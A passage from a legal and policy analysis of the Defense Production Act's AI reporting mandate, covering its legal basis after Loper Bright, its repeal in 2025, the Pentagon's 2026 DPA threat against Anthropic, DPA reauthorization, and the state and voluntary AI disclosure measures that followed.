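The major questions doctrine may therefore matter less than it appeared to when Mehra was writing. In *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), the law professor Ronald Levin argues that the tariff decision weakened the doctrine. He notes that Justice Barrett, who joined Roberts, now describes her version of it as ordinary statutory interpretation. A weaker doctrine would help the government defend its power to require reports, but the government would still have to explain how bioweapons tests help it administer the DPA.

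### Judicial deference after June 2024

Under the 1984 decision *Chevron*, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. BIS published its draft less than three months later, so it could not have expected a court to accept its reading of "national defense" or "industry studies" just because the reading was reasonable.

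Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still leave choices to the executive branch, and the Court gave the word "appropriate" as an example of how it does so. Section 705 uses that word and adds "in his discretion". A judge would have had to decide independently whether the reports served the DPA's purposes. If they did, the president would have had considerable freedom to choose what to ask and how often.

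Bullock argued in October 2024 that it was hard to make a reasonable case that the proposed rule was illegal. He did not discuss *Loper Bright* or the major questions doctrine, and was probably too confident about the less conventional parts of the mandate.

### What a court would have had to decide

No court appears to have ruled on the mandate. A lawsuit would probably have had to come from a company required to report. Bullock found that none of the leading developers that commented on the draft had objected to mandatory reporting in principle, and many had already promised to share similar information. The twenty state attorneys general who wrote to the Commerce Department in early 2024 to challenge its authority did not have to report anything, so they would have struggled to show the injury that federal courts require. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

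If a developer had sued, the court could have ruled on each part of the mandate separately. It could have accepted the questions about training, clusters and the security of weights as requests for information about industrial capacity, and told BIS to define the scope of any other questions in advance. The tests for biological weapons and self-replication would have been the hardest to decide. To uphold those, the court would have had to find that the president can use section 705 to learn about a danger even when the DPA gives him only indirect ways of dealing with it.

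## What became of the requirement after January 2025

In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's order, calling it dangerous and blaming it for holding back innovation. The platform did not mention the reporting mandate or the DPA.

Trump kept the promise on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, by signing Executive Order 14148, which rescinded Biden's AI order along with many others. He also froze pending regulations that day. On January 23 he signed another order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, in which he directed his technology advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or revoke whatever did not "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In the same order he commissioned the AI Action Plan, which Ball later helped write.

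### The unfinished rule

The Biden administration never published a final version of the BIS rule, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). Trump's freeze then stopped the rule from advancing until his own officials had reviewed it. ARI thought the rule unlikely to survive as written because some Republicans in Congress had objected to using the DPA this way. BIS does not appear to have finished the rule since, and it is unclear whether the bureau ever formally withdrew it. Either way, a proposed rule has no legal force, so no company ever had to file the quarterly reports.

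The mandatory survey of January 2024 had legal force because BIS issued it under section 705. A company that had ignored it might in theory have faced a penalty even after Trump rescinded the order. But the survey did not set a schedule for future reports, and after January 20, 2025, Commerce was no longer instructed to request more. Developers therefore appear to have had no continuing federal duty to report new models or computing clusters.

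Voluntary arrangements continued. The AI Safety Institute survived the repeal because Commerce had created it under powers the department already had. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not make test results public or cover every frontier company.

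Rescinding the order did not change Section 705, because only Congress can change a statute. Trump could have sent AI developers a new survey the next day, and any later president could do the same while the DPA remains in force. BIS still studies other industries. In November 2026, it and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing entities on the obstacles to using 3D printing in defense production. Newsroom America lists the survey among its DPA news.

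### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

Thirteen months after the repeal, the Trump administration threatened to use a much stronger part of the DPA against an AI company. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had accepted those terms, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that within 180 days all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the new terms by that Friday.

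Writing before the deadline, Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I. Rozenshtein had written with Ball against state AI safety laws.

Title I lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' orders. Applied to Claude, this power would give the Pentagon priority access to the same product that other customers buy. Agencies use it regularly, including for software, and it was not in dispute. Under Title I, the president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but courts have hardly tested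 it.

Section 705 is much milder, because a company that answers the government's questions can still decide what to build, whom to sell it to and on what terms.

The strength of the Pentagon's case depended on what it wanted. If it wanted the existing model without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that the product was unchanged and only the terms of sale were different. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the service and that it did not sell Claude to anyone without them. Commerce Department rules give a company some help, since they let it refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms, unless the department directs otherwise. Bullock, the mandate's main legal defender, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured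 the government.

Making Anthropic retrain Claude to remove its safety training would have been harder to justify, because a retrained model looks like a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, has argued that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to let the government demand products a company does not normally make. The government could reply that the DPA's definition of services includes developing critical technology. The government would also have faced the major questions doctrine and the unsettled First Amendment question of whether a company's choices in training a model are a form of expression.

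The closest comparison is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. But the FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that gives no power over production. The DPA expressly lets the government compel companies to do some things, so the Pentagon would have started from a stronger legal position.

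Both sides could cite Biden's mandate. It made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not apply to AI at all, since a president had already used the act on AI developers. But Biden had used only the power to gather information, so Anthropic could accept that the act covers AI and still argue that Title I did not authorise this particular demand.

The mandate is not worth much as a precedent to either of them, because no court had reviewed it and section 705 is worded differently from Title I. The Pentagon had a stronger case than BIS in one respect, because it wanted a product for the armed forces, which is what the DPA is for. BIS had struggled to connect tests for biological weapons with military supply. But the Pentagon's case was difficult because of how much it wanted to compel.

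The threat was also hard to reconcile with the administration's other positions. Republicans had called the reporting mandate overreach, and Rozenshtein considered Title I compulsion "orders of magnitude more coercive". Hegseth was describing Anthropic as a risk to the military's supply chain while threatening to invoke a law whose use presumes that the company's technology is essential. Rozenshtein suggested that the legal uncertainty might be the point, since a credible threat could change the company's behaviour without any order. Anthropic still held to its terms at the deadline, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products.

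### The act's expiry and renewal

Section 705, like most of the DPA's powers, expires unless Congress renews it. These powers lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. A stopgap funding law passed that November moved the expiry date from September 30, 2025 to January 30, 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Defense Situation Report* (2025). The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (2025) records that Congress then put a further renewal in the annual defense bill. That renewal extended the act to September 30, 2026.

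Congress met that deadline with another temporary extension. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* summarizes the next stopgap funding bill, which includes a section keeping the DPA in force until the stopgap ends, on December 11, 2026 at the latest. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill passed the Senate 90–6 and the House 370–48, and became law in early September. By late November lawmakers were discussing another stopgap, according to Rosenberg (2026), in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*. The DPA was therefore still in force in early December, with about a week left.

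If the DPA lapsed, section 705 might remain usable for a time. It lets the president collect information while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". But the information must help him enforce or administer the act, and there would be little left to administer. The extra two years would be more useful for closing old cases than for starting a new reporting program.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) would extend the DPA to 2031 and change section 705. Representative Warren Davidson introduced the bill the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei. It would delete "or appropriate, in his discretion" from the standard for what the president may require, leaving only "necessary". It would also limit industry studies to information "essential" to performing them.

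Those deletions would remove the government's best textual grounds for seeking judicial deference on any future AI mandate after *Loper Bright*. BIS would have to show that it needed each kind of information. Information about training plans and computing clusters would probably still qualify as part of a study of industrial capacity. Open-ended questions like those in the 2024 draft would be much harder to defend.

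Another part of the bill would help the government by adding public health emergency preparedness and response to the DPA's definition of national defense. An official who wanted to know whether a model could help someone make a pathogen could then argue that the answer was needed to prepare for an epidemic. That is a more direct connection to national defense than any the mandate's defenders had in 2024.

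The bill would also raise the maximum fine for withholding information tenfold, to $100,000, and keep the possible prison term. It would bar the president from using section 705 to collect sensitive personal information, which AI safety reports rarely need to contain. Anyone challenging an action under the DPA would have to sue in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

The bill might limit threats like Hegseth's too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), it would allow the president to use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The condition may be narrower than that, because the bill attaches it to an existing restriction on controlling how a material is distributed across the civilian market. The Pentagon could argue that this restriction doesn't cover a demand on a single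 software supplier. Presidents also keep many national emergencies in force at once, so the condition might be easy to meet.

The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. In June, Davidson offered it as an amendment to the next annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Congress had also used an annual defense bill for the previous renewal. But the Congressional Research Service found that, as of mid-August, no senator had introduced a companion bill.

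### What developers must disclose now

No single requirement has replaced the mandate. Two states have passed disclosure laws, while the federal government relies mostly on voluntary cooperation.

| Measure | Who discloses | What, and to whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's mandate, 2023–2025 | Developers of the largest models and holders of large computing clusters | Training plans, security measures and red-team results, to BIS in confidence | Fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both |
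| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to those with revenue above $500 million | Safety frameworks and model reports, to the public; serious incidents and summaries of some risk assessments, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers, with the same compute and revenue thresholds | Safety frameworks, to the public; serious incidents, to the state | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
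| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, to federal agencies | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Companies that volunteer | Safety controls, to outside auditors | None |

SB 53 comes closest to the old mandate in a little-noticed requirement that large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so a company can be franker in them than in a published report. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours for incident reports. Biden's mandate set no deadline for them.

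But neither state requires advance notice of a training run or collects information on computing clusters. California learns about a model mainly when its developer releases it or when something goes wrong. SB 53 requires release reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Kaplan's account of Anthropic's 2026 models is right, most of them would not have needed a report, although the company's general safety framework would still have applied.

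The federal order of June 2026 covers models based on what they can do. Trump told the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities, which would determine whether a system was a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models are asked to give the government up to 30 days to examine them before sharing them with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. In one way this goes further than Biden's mandate, because officials can test the model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. Using capability tests also avoids missing efficient models that fall below a compute threshold.

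It is much narrower, however. The tests concern cyberattacks, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help design a pathogen would not qualify. The review also comes after training, when the developer already has model weights to protect. And a developer can decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major companies decline, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The administration has not relied on cooperation alone, though. According to the same report, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

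The White House Accord, which Trump and the companies signed on September 29, 2026, adds outside scrutiny of the companies themselves. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor with good access could learn more than BIS would have from a questionnaire. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company that broke them would not face the legal penalties under section 705.

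Federal reporting would become compulsory again only if Congress passed a law or the government used section 705 again. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Biden's mandate did not include the power to block models. None of the proposals had become law by December 4, 2026.
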